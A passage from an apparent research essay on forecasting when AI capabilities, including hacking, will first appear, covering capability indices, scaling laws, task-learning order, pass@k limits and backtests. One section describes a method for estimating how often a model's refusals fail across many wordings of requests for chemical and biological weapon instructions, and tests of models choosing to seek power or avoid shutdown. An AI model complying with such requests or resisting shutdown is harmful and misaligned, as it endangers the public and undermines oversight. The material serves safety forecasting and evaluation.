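Part of this agreement is due to time. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks that cover several years of models will look closely related. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, in which the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. When Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, the main factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 percent to about 60 percent. Models of the same age still differ in general ability, but strengths and weaknesses in particular fields explain more of the differences between them than they do between models of different ages.

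Even when a benchmark shares 79 percent of its variance with general ability, models reach a given level on it at different general scores. If the general scores of the models in the sample have a standard deviation of 7 ECI points, the scores at which models reach that level will typically vary by 3.6 points. The variation will usually be larger for a single task, because a benchmark averages over many tasks.

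A more detailed profile of a model can improve predictions a little. Zhu predicted models' results on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from their results on the other eleven. With linear methods, using three factors instead of one reduced the error by only about 4 percent of the variance of the scores. With decision tree methods, one factor did better than three.

### A shared order of tasks

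A general factor could exist even if each family of models learned difficult tasks in its own order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested the order directly by following nine models from four families through training. The 91 tasks were simple, such as copying a word or putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. A task's onset was the first saved copy of the model that passed a fixed accuracy on it.

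The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late. The orders were at least moderately similar even between a model trained mainly on code and one trained mainly on ordinary language. But at a correlation of 0.81, a forecaster who used one model's order to predict another's would still get about one pair of tasks in five the wrong way round, if the onsets follow a bell curve.

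The figure may also be too high. Tasks that a model never learned tied for last place in its order, so tasks too hard for every model increased the agreement. The models had at most 13 billion parameters. Their orders agreed well only when each onset was dated by a fixed accuracy level, and the consistency disappeared when it was dated by a share of the model's own best result.

Among frontier models, the order depends on the developer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, compared models' actual benchmark scores with those predicted from their general scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models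 did worse.

Onset questions are usually about the first success by anyone. If one developer's models reliably do better at coding than their general scores predict, they will probably pass a coding threshold first, and at a lower ECI than the average developer's models would need. An ECI threshold fitted to all developers together then gives a date that is too late.

### Thresholds estimated from weaker models

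When no model has passed a task, a forecaster has to estimate its threshold from partial success. Suppose a model with an ECI of 160 breaks into a test network in 5 runs out of 100, and a model with an ECI of 167 does so in 15. Putting both results into the ECI formula gives a slope of 0.17 and a difficulty of about 177, which is the ECI at which she should expect 50 percent success.

This estimate is fragile. If the second model had succeeded 10 times, the threshold would be 188, and with 20 successes it would be 173. A model with a true success rate of 15 percent would get 10 or fewer successes, or 20 or more, about one time in five by chance. The forecaster also assumes that the logistic curve holds from 15 percent to 50 percent, where she has no data.

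If the weaker models never succeed, the forecaster knows even less, because a task that is slightly too hard looks the same as one that is far too hard on the flat bottom of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. For a dangerous capability, overestimating difficulty is worse than underestimating it, because it makes the onset look further away than it is.

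Long extrapolations from good data have a similar problem. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws several times to separate samples of small training runs, with 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because the samples gave very different estimates of the lowest loss any model could reach. The best remedy is to test models closer to the threshold, or to break the task into easier parts on which they already sometimes succeed.

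### Training data and methods

Even a well-estimated threshold may move when developers change how they train their models. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to investigate which changes matter. They plotted each model's loss on ordinary text against its loss on the right answers to test questions. Models trained with the same recipe lay along one curve, so a forecaster could predict one loss from the other. They then changed one part of the recipe at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on that curve.

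Models built on Mamba, an architecture quite unlike the usual one, stayed very close to the curve, and so did models with a different size, context length or optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). But changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one data set moved it slightly.

Lourie and colleagues build on this finding. They say that two models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. When they checked this, two architectures with equal loss did about equally well on a few easy tests. They add that the match between loss and capabilities no longer holds if the data change.

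If a company trains a series of models on the same text and the small ones learn a skill at a certain loss, the larger ones should learn it at about the same loss, even if they have a better architecture. This is one of the best arguments for forecasting from aggregates, but the experiments behind it mostly used small models and multiple-choice tests, and they don't cover the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. People outside a company also usually don't know whether its training text has changed.

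The ECI partly avoids the problem because it is based on task results rather than loss. If better data improve all skills equally, the ECI rises and models still pass each capability threshold at the same score. But if the new data are mainly security exercises, models will probably pass a hacking threshold at a lower ECI than before.

### Why domain scores can't show trends by field

One way to look for such changes is to compute a separate score for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, and re-estimates the models' capability from each field's benchmarks alone. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160, it does as well at mathematics as a typical model with an ECI of 160. Its domain residual, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points.

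Epoch AI warns against using the Math ECI's rise over several years to judge whether mathematics is improving faster than other fields, because the method scales every domain score to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. Suppose that models master an easy, a medium and a hard mathematics benchmark within one year, while the best general ECI rises by 14 points. The fit then places the easy and hard benchmarks about 14 points apart, and the Math ECI rises by about 14 points. If the same progress took three years, the general ECI would rise by 42 points, the fit would place the easy and hard benchmarks 42 points apart, and the Math ECI would again rise by 14 points a year. When all models improve faster in mathematics, the method therefore estimates smaller differences in difficulty between the benchmarks, and the Math ECI rises no faster.

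Domain scores can still show a sudden jump, or that one company's models have moved from below average to above average in a field. But they can't show whether ability in a whole field is growing faster than general ability, which would make a forecaster's date too late. For hacking, Epoch AI has a separate Cyber ECI, which adds 34 security benchmarks because the general index contains almost none, and then uses the same procedure.

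### Special training for the target

A general ability could dominate benchmark scores for two reasons, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, models have many unrelated abilities, which rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both cases produce nearly the same benchmark scores.

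If general ability is deep, a dangerous skill will arrive when the aggregate trend predicts, even if nobody wants it. If general ability is contingent, the skill will arrive late or not at all unless someone works on it, and early if someone works hard on it. Few customers ask for help with biological weapons, but many companies pay for models that find flaws in software.

The "Claudiness" in the title is modest evidence for the contingent case. After general ability, the next component in the data separated Claude models from the rest, though it was only borderline significant. Claude models were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently didn't spread to everything. A better test would be to give models an unusual task that no developer has trained for and see whether their results follow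 their general scores, but outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

Targeted training can make forecasts based on an aggregate score too early or too late. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which makes their ECI too high. A forecaster who relies on such a score will expect other skills too soon. Training a model on the capability being forecast can make the prediction too late. If a criminal group trained an open-weight model only on breaking into computer systems, the model's hacking could improve by the equivalent of 10 ECI points while its general score stayed the same or fell.

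### From points to months

A forecaster can convert all of these errors into time with one formula:

error in months = 12 × (error in points) / (points per year)

Suppose the best model has an ECI of 174, the target capability's threshold is 185 ± 8, and the best score grows by 14 points a year. The gap is 11 points, so the forecast onset is 12 × 11/14 ≈ 9 months away, give or take 12 × 8/14 ≈ 7 months.

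If the 8 points are one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, there is also about an 8 percent chance that the threshold is below 174. In that case the best current model can already do the task, which testers can check directly.

The threshold of 185 is invented, but the growth rate comes from Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI found that the best ECI has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Its earlier analysis put the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. Using 15 instead of 14 changes the example's forecast by less than a month. A return to 6 points a year would change the forecast to 22 months, give or take 16, so a break in the trend matters far more than the exact slope.

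The forecast also depends on the starting point. Epoch AI's trend line was at 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November, about 5 points above the line. If this model is unusually good and the frontier soon returns to the line, the forecaster should start from 168.8, and the onset is 14 months away instead of 9. If growth has sped up to 20 points a year, she should start from 174, and the onset is less than 7 months away. The data behind the trend line end before the record, so we can't use them to tell which is right.

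Other errors convert in the same way, at the current rate of 14 points a year:

| Source of error | Points | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Typical variation between models on a benchmark, in the earlier example | 3.6 | 3 |
| Best model is 5 points better in the field than its general score | 5 | 4 |
| Threshold known only to be that of a typical ARC-AGI question | 9 | 7 |
| Special training worth 10 points | 10 | 9 |
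| 10 or 20 successes in 100 runs by the second test model | 14 | 12 |
| Threshold known only to be that of a typical WeirdML question | 23 | 19 |

Independent errors partly cancel. An error of 8 points in the threshold and one of 3.6 points from the model give a combined error of 8.8 points, or 7.5 months. Reducing the largest error, usually the one in the threshold, therefore helps most. But some errors shift the date in a known direction. Special training for the target and the lead of the strongest developer in a field both make the onset earlier, so the forecaster should move the date earlier rather than only widen the range.

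### Does capability have a scale?

All of these calculations treat ECI points as equal units, like centimetres. Some critics object that AI capability has no natural scale. A test can show that one model is better at mathematics than another, but scoring ten points higher could mean a small gain in mathematical ability or a huge one. IQ has the same problem, since nobody can say whether the step from 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145.

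According to Epoch AI, a jump of 10 points should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the ECI scale. The critics reply that this equality comes from the logistic function. Other S-shaped functions can fit the same scores about as well but space the models differently. The choice of benchmarks also affects the spacing. Many newer tests have steep slopes and suit reasoning models, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may be due to a change in the tests, though this is far from proven.

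The objection is right about the units, but only some steps of the forecast need them:

| Step | Does it need a scale with meaningful intervals? |
|---|---|
| Ranking models by ability | No |
| Checking whether the best model has passed the threshold | No |
| Finding when a known path of progress crosses a known threshold | No |
| Estimating the threshold from low success rates | Yes |
| Extending past growth as a straight line | Yes |
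| Converting an error in points into months at a constant rate | Yes |

A child reaches a pencil mark on a wall on the same day whether the parents measure height with an accurate tape or an unevenly stretched one. The choice of tape matters when they predict that day by measuring the remaining gap and assuming the child will keep growing at last year's rate.

Time horizons, the length of task that models can complete half the time, show how much the choice of scale can matter. When the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose this still holds and the best model's time horizon is now 10 hours. The threshold of 185 is then 2.2 doublings away, at 46 hours. Over the past year, the time horizon has grown by 8.6 hours, from about 1.4 hours. A straight line in hours would put the onset more than four years away, compared with nine months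 for a straight line in ECI points.

The forecaster has good reason to reject the first answer, because time horizons have grown exponentially for years and a straight line in hours fits that history badly. A straight line in ECI points has fitted well since 2024. To extend it, she only has to believe that the index will keep rising at the same rate up to the threshold, even if the points don't all represent equal amounts of "true" capability.

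The critics' point about benchmarks remains a problem for that belief. A threshold of 185 is higher than any model's score so far, and results from future models and benchmarks will determine how far above 174 it is. Epoch AI re-estimates all scores together as new results arrive, so even old models' scores can change. The forecaster should also record the test results behind her threshold so that she can recalculate it whenever the scale changes.

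## Which data about the spread of skills improve the forecast

Suppose the next generation of models raises the score on a 200-task benchmark from 30 to 40 percent by solving 20 of the 140 unsolved tasks. A forecaster who knows nothing about the order in which models learn the tasks should give the task she is forecasting a 14 percent chance of being solved. The chance is close to 100 percent if she knows that her task is next in the order, and close to zero if she knows that it is the hardest. With only partial knowledge, such as evidence that the 20 will come from the 40 easiest unsolved tasks and that hers is one of the 40, the chance is 50 percent.

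The average hides these differences, but forecasters can recover some of the lost information by testing models differently.

### Success rates for every task

The full threshold distribution shows how many more tasks models will be able to solve after the next gain in ability. The benchmark curve shows this distribution only up to the level of the best model so far, just as total output in Houthakker's economy gives no information about cells that haven't opened. Results for single tasks give some information somewhat above that level, because models often solve a task occasionally before they solve it reliably. With a slope of 0.21 in the ECI formula, a model that succeeds in 20 percent of runs is about 7 points below the task's 50 percent threshold, and one that succeeds in 2 percent of runs is about 19 points below it.

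To collect these data, testers have to run several models of different strength on every task many times and publish the success rate for each task instead of the total. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, did this to predict how a model with 70 billion parameters would score on eight benchmarks. They trained eight smaller models, with 122 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same mix of data and had each model attempt every question 100 times, which gave them eight success rates per question. They used an algorithm to group questions with similar sets of rates, then fitted a separate curve of accuracy against compute to each group.

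Grouping questions by difficulty improves the forecast because average accuracy doesn't depend on average loss alone. A model with a loss of L on an answer produces that answer with probability e^(−L). If its loss is 0.1 on one question and 4 on another, its success rates are 90 and 2 percent, for an average of 46 percent. Putting the average loss of 2.05 into the same formula gives 13 percent. This error shrinks when the questions in a group are about equally hard.

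Xu and colleagues dropped groups of questions on which scores improved little with scale or seemed to be heading for a low ceiling. They predicted the score on the remaining questions and converted it into a score for the whole benchmark. Their predictions had a mean error of 1.55 percentage points and a maximum error of 2.68. The mean error was 5.29 points for a method that predicts scores from loss and 3.10 points for the best method that fits one curve to a benchmark's total score.

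This is a clear improvement, but the test was easier than forecasting a first success. For the conversion, the researchers used the results of Qwen2-72B, a model about as strong as the one they wanted to predict. Without it, the mean error rose to 2.65 points. Forecasters have no such reference when they try to date the first success on a task. The dropped questions also included many hard mathematics problems that the 12-billion-parameter model almost never solved. A dangerous task that no model has completed would be among the dropped questions, and the conversion estimates how many of those the large model will solve, but not which ones.

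The eight benchmarks covered mathematics, reasoning, knowledge, coding and reading, but no dangerous capabilities. The same design would also cost far more for long tasks. If one run of a simulated break-in costs $100, running each of 50 such tasks 100 times with each of five models would cost $2.5 million.

### The target's own record

The forecaster also needs to know where her target lies in the distribution. The direct way to find out is to test the target, or a close substitute, on the same models as the other tasks and keep the results from every earlier model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this record is valuable. The researchers trained a small neural network to forecast how accuracy on a single task will change during a training run. Its inputs are the task's accuracy so far, the amount of compute between measurements,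 and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text, which an ordinary loss figure would average.

The network learned from 144 training runs across six model sizes and 24 sets of training data, with results on 66 tasks. In the test, it was given the first 20 percent of a new run and predicted the rest. Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve of accuracy against average loss. The researchers gave the usual method an advantage by supplying the true future loss.

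Most of the improvement didn't come from the token probabilities. A version of the network without any loss data achieved about 90 percent of the reduction in error, and the token probabilities added the other 10 percent. Adding average loss instead brought no benefit at all. Someone with a limited budget should therefore collect the target's past results before anything more elaborate. (The comparison changes the formula as well as the data, so it doesn't show how much of the 90 percent is due to the record alone.)

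Hu and colleagues also had the network predict ranges, and those meant to contain 80 percent of outcomes contained 77.6 percent. The network did well on 13 tasks that weren't in its training data, and on models up to 12 times larger than any in that data. However, all the tasks were classification tasks, where guessing gets some answers right, and none tested a dangerous capability. The network forecasts the rest of a training run that has already begun, so its error rates don't apply to models that developers haven't started training.

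If a model has always failed a task, its scores give forecasters little to extrapolate. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* compared tasks by the model's internal activity instead. For each task, the researchers extracted a list of numbers that represents the computation the model performs. Tasks with similar lists had similar learning curves, so the researchers could predict the curve of a task that combines several operations, such as translating a word and capitalising it, from the curves of similar tasks. These predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variance, depending on the model.

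This method needs a model that can already do the task at least sometimes, because the researchers computed each list only from prompts that the model had answered correctly. It also became much less accurate when they used only simple tasks to predict the combined ones. Both limitations make it less useful for forecasting tasks that are too dangerous or expensive to test repeatedly.

### The order in other model families

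Often the only good record comes from another developer's models. It helps only if the two families learn tasks in similar orders, which testers can check by giving both the same tasks and computing the rank correlation between the two orders. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports an average correlation of 0.81, with values ranging from 0.93 between two sizes of OLMo-2 to 0.64 between the larger of those and a small Pythia model.

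Even with a correlation of 0.81, the order in which another family solved the tasks is much better for ruling tasks out than for predicting which ones will be solved next. In the 200-task example, suppose the other family solved the target 70th, in the middle of the 20 tasks that the next generation would solve if the orders were identical. If thresholds follow a bell curve in both families, the chance that the next generation solves the target is only about 29 percent, twice the base rate. A correlation of 0.93 raises it to 44 percent. If the other family solved the target 190th, the chance is about 0.2 percent with a correlation of 0.81.

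Model families can master tasks in different orders even when every learning curve is smooth. Wang (2026) points out in *Coupled Scaling* that the scale at which a model passes a threshold depends on the starting size of its error, how fast the error falls, and the floor below which it can't fall. Suppose one family's error is 10/x^0.5 on task A and 10/x^0.4 on task B, where x is the model's scale, and a model masters a task when its error reaches 1. The family masters A at a scale of 100 and B at 316. If a second family learns B at the same rate but its error on A is 10/x^0.35, it masters A only at about 720, after B. A developer who changes the architecture or the optimiser can therefore reverse the order in which a model masters two tasks without making it worse at either in the long run.

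Neither work shows whether different families would master the steps of a cyberattack in the same order.

### Domain residuals that move together

A model that is better at software engineering than its general score predicts may also be better at hacking. A forecaster can check this by correlating the domain residuals of many models in the two fields. If the residuals are correlated, she can use plentiful data from one field to correct a forecast in the other. Suppose that residuals in each field have a standard deviation of 5 ECI points and that their correlation is 0.6. If a model is 5 points above expectation in software engineering, she should expect it to be 3 points above expectation in hacking. If scores rise by 14 points a year, this makes the forecast hacking onset about two and a half months earlier. The standard deviation of the hacking residual also falls from 5 points to 4.

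The closest published method is a set of skill-based scaling laws that Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, fitted to 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. They assume that a few underlying skills produce all the benchmark scores, and they model each skill with a formula borrowed from economics:

skill = α + β₁·log(s) + β₂·log(t) + β₃·log(s)·log(t)

Here s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. The first three terms have the same form as the logarithm of a Cobb-Douglas function, with parameters and tokens in place of labour and capital. The last term lets the effect of more data depend on model size. All families share the β constants, but each has its own α for each skill, which measures how efficiently it turns size and data into that skill. A family unusually good at reasoning gets a higher α for reasoning, and the formula then predicts higher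 scores on every benchmark that requires reasoning.

When the researchers used three skills, they named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, while knowledge depended strongly on both size and data. The order in which models become able to do tasks can therefore depend on what developers increase, as with the two inputs in Houthakker's economy. If developers make models larger without adding much data, models should become able to do tasks that need reasoning earlier relative to those that need knowledge.

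Modeling benchmarks with a few shared skills gave errors similar to or lower than fitting each benchmark separately, which suggests that little information is lost. This approach also predicted Llama 3 70B's results on a coding test with decent accuracy, without using any data from Llama 3 70B to estimate its skills. Reasoning was by far the most important skill for that prediction.

The skills are still rather loosely defined. Maia Polo and colleagues named them by looking at which benchmarks went together, and their interpretation of instruction following no longer worked when they fitted four skills instead of three. The method also usually needs results from at least one model in a family before it can predict the others. As with the other methods so far, the benchmarks include no hacking or biology tests of the kind that concern safety policy. A forecaster could add such tests only if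 enough models had taken them.

### Prerequisites

A model has to learn the skills that a capability requires before it can have the capability itself. Knowing the prerequisites of a dangerous capability could therefore give a forecaster an earliest date and a list of warning signs. To get this information, the forecaster has to break the capability into parts and test each one separately.

The evidence that models learn simple tasks before the tasks that combine them is mixed. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that a combined task appeared no earlier than its component tasks in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases it appeared before only one component, and in three cases, all of which involved picking out a word's first letter, it appeared before both.

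Even the cases that fit may simply reflect difficulty. Combined tasks are usually harder than simple ones, and different models can all learn harder tasks later whether or not the tasks build on one another. Wang tested this with the study's published data, using 29 tasks with 46 prerequisite links, by measuring how often two models learned a pair of tasks in the same order. At first, the order seemed to match more often for linked pairs. But these pairs consisted of a simple and a combined task, while the unlinked pairs consisted of two simple tasks.

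For each combined task, Wang then compared how well its timing agreed with that of its own components and with that of unrelated simple tasks. When Wang judged timing by the whole accuracy curve, agreement was only 0.029 higher with the task's own components, on a scale from 0 to 1 (range −0.035 to 0.093). When Wang used the steepest rise instead, agreement was 0.068 lower with the components (range −0.175 to 0.033). The data come from only four training runs, so a moderate effect could still exist, but a forecaster shouldn't assume one.

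Part of the problem is that a model may not need every component in the researchers' design. It can learn to reach an answer directly, as the small networks studied by Minniti and colleagues apparently did when the combined tasks were common. A human hacker might learn to write programs before learning to find flaws in them, but a model won't necessarily learn these skills in that order.

Steps that the target capability strictly requires are safer to use. If an attack can't succeed without administrator rights on a server, and a model obtains them in 3 percent of runs, the whole attack can't succeed in more than 3 percent of those runs. This limit holds however the steps are correlated. But it applies only under the test conditions, and a model that finds a way around the server no longer needs the rights. Neither the original study nor the reanalysis tested prerequisites of dangerous capabilities.

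### The upper tail of many attempts

An average success rate also doesn't show how much a model could achieve with thousands of attempts. The retry formula requires the success rate on each task, which tests with few attempts per task don't measure well. If a model tries each of a million tasks once and solves half, it may have a 50 percent chance on every task, or it may always solve the same half, in which case retries add nothing. A second attempt at each task would distinguish the two cases, but adding another million tasks, each tried once, would not.

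Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that if testers make n attempts per task and keep only the overall distribution of successes, they can calculate the average result for up to n attempts. They usually can't determine the result for more than n attempts, because different spreads of difficulty fit the same data equally well. Singh and Singh measured this uncertainty using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem, for two Llama models on mathematics and programming. When estimated from 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range for both models on one mathematics benchmark shrank to about 3 percent.

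Forecasters can narrow the range by assuming a shape for the spread of difficulty. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* assumes a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and uses most of its attempts on the problems that look hardest. Its data include AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. But Singh and Singh found a case in grade-school mathematics where this kind of fit understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. The method also assumes that each attempt is independent, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

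The method with the most direct test on dangerous behaviour comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from the fact that a model which refuses a harmful request almost every time may still comply once in a million tries, and that some wordings of the request work much better than others. The method estimates how well the best wording will work among many more than the testers tried:

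1. Estimate the probability p that each test query produces the harmful output.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Suppose the most effective of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the most effective of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the most effective of 10,000 has a 0.2 percent chance and the most effective of 100,000 has a 1.7 percent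 chance, even though the average query shows almost no risk.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using up to 100,000 queries for each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72 percent across all settings. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse. It underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

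Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, because this takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, where its errors were again smaller than the simpler method's.

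The method's main limitation for predicting when a capability will first appear is that it holds the model fixed. It forecasts what happens when more people query an existing model, and in the misuse tests it mostly measures how often the model's refusals fail. It can't predict whether the next model will have knowledge that this one lacks. It also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but real attackers adapt. The method would be most useful just after a model's release, when successes that were rare in testing might become common in real use.

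### What past models can't show

All of these data describe existing models, so they can't show how far a new training method will move a threshold. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, give an idea of how often this matters. They used thousands of models to estimate the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

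On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent, so past data remained a good guide even though developers kept changing their methods. On hard mathematics, however, the boundary kept rising, which means models achieved more with the same pretraining compute. All six are ordinary benchmarks, so the study can't show whether the boundary for hacking would stay stable or rise as it did for mathematics.

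Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training recipe could raise the boundary, and that more newer models than expected would then score above the old one. For example, 12 of the next 100 models might exceed a boundary that only two should. But this test works only after developers have trained those models, and a boundary for a whole benchmark doesn't show which tasks models have improved on.

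In the 200-task example, suppose a developer finds a way to train models on millions of simulated break-ins, and this moves the target from 190th in the order to 65th. Even if the old task-level results, the orders of other families and the prerequisites were all accurate, the forecaster would still put the chance near zero when a model was about to solve the task. She could detect the change by running the target on the first model trained in the new way, even a small one, but not by testing the old models further.

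## Backtests of general scores on single benchmarks

A backtest hides some past results, fits a forecasting method to the rest and measures how far its predictions miss. Researchers have run several backtests that predict from general scores, mostly on whole benchmarks because these have long public records. General scores can predict a benchmark well for models that already exist, but a real forecast made about a year ahead was 6 points too high for software engineering and 16 points too low for hacking.

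### Common factors behind many tests

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made the best early case for general scores in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the results of 77 open models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97 percent.

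Their method has two links:

S = θ·log(C) + ν

logit(target score) = β·S + α

C is training compute, and S is a model's position on the components. The second line describes an S-shaped curve because the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the inverse of the logistic function. All families share β and α, but each has its own θ and ν because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

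Sharing the second link lets a forecaster pool models from many families. A single family usually has only three to five sizes, so none may fall on the steep part of a curve. Using dozens of models, Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that had looked emergent followed smooth S-curves, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They also predicted GPT-4's results on tests of AI agents by fitting only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

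This is good evidence that some apparent jumps come only from gaps between model sizes. But the GPT-4 prediction starts from GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so it can't be used to forecast when a model that strong will exist. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out that the method needs test results from a new model family before it can predict anything about that family. A forecaster can start from compute instead if she uses a family that researchers have already tested, but her forecast will be too low because it leaves out the better training methods of later families.

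Earlier in 2024, David Owen modelled BIG-Bench results as a function of compute. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. This is compatible with Ruan and colleagues' success in predicting GPT-4's performance on agent tests, because scores on those tests are totals over many tasks and so are more like Owen's aggregate than his individual tasks.

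### Tasks that depart from the trend

In 2025, Google DeepMind interpreted the evidence as showing that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare, but tasks can also surprise forecasters in other ways. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) followed the simplest kind of scaling law, in which the task score changes linearly with a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, fluctuated too much to extrapolate or improved suddenly.

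The 39 percent figure depends on what counts as a regular trend and which models are tested, so it isn't the share of tasks that anyone can forecast. Lourie and colleagues count an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning, but Ruan and colleagues count it as a success once enough models lie along it. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while a set with a wider range of losses showed a clearer trend.

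Small changes in the set-up can also change the shape of a trend. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction with scale in the first study but closely followed a scaling law in the second. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss also matters. On one reading test, the training data that looked better when the researchers measured loss on web text looked worse when they measured it on code. A forecaster who borrows a law from someone else's experiment should therefore check that it holds for her own models and test format.

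Zhang and colleagues' work on prescriptive scaling found a stable upper boundary on four of six benchmarks, which is more encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. In most cases they fitted the boundary to three months of models and checked it on the next three, and only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered. The share of new models below the boundary was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that did not depend on compute. Over a few months, therefore, knowing a model's compute improved the boundary's calibration only modestly.

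Over a longer period, scores on different benchmarks rose by different amounts. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that a 13-billion-parameter model could be expected to reach at the beginning and end of their data. It rose from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and from 3 to 94 percent on hard mathematics, a gain more than twice as large. A forecaster who used model size as the general measure would have missed both gains.

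### From release date to benchmark score

To forecast a benchmark for models that don't exist yet, Pimpale and colleagues added a step that predicts the general score from the calendar. Their procedure, published in February 2025, works as follows:

1. List the models with their release dates and general scores, and keep those that no earlier model had beaten. These are the frontier models.
2. Fit a straight line to the frontier models' general scores over time.
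3. Fit an S-curve that converts general scores into benchmark scores. This step uses all the models, on the assumption that weak and strong models share the same curve.
4. Extend the line to the date of interest, read off the general score and convert it.

Suppose the best model has a general score of 1,300 and the trend line rises by 100 points a year. Suppose also that models reach 50 percent on a benchmark at a general score of 1,350, and that the S-curve has a slope of 0.02. The best model should score σ(0.02 × (1,300 − 1,350)) = σ(−1), or 27 percent, on the benchmark today. In a year, the best model should have a general score of 1,400 and a benchmark score of σ(1), or 73 percent.

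A straight line inside an S-curve gives another S-curve, so this forecast has the same mathematical form as one that fits the benchmark score to the date directly. The general score helps by letting the forecaster use more data, not by making the curve more flexible. Step 3 can include every weaker model, and step 2 can include every frontier model, even those never tested on the benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions of the method. Two predicted the benchmark directly, from either release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a general score, then used it to predict the benchmark. The general score was either the first principal component of the other benchmarks or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer. They left the target benchmark out of the principal component because the general score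 would otherwise include some of the results it was meant to predict.

The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. The researchers divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each version to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| General score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
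|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
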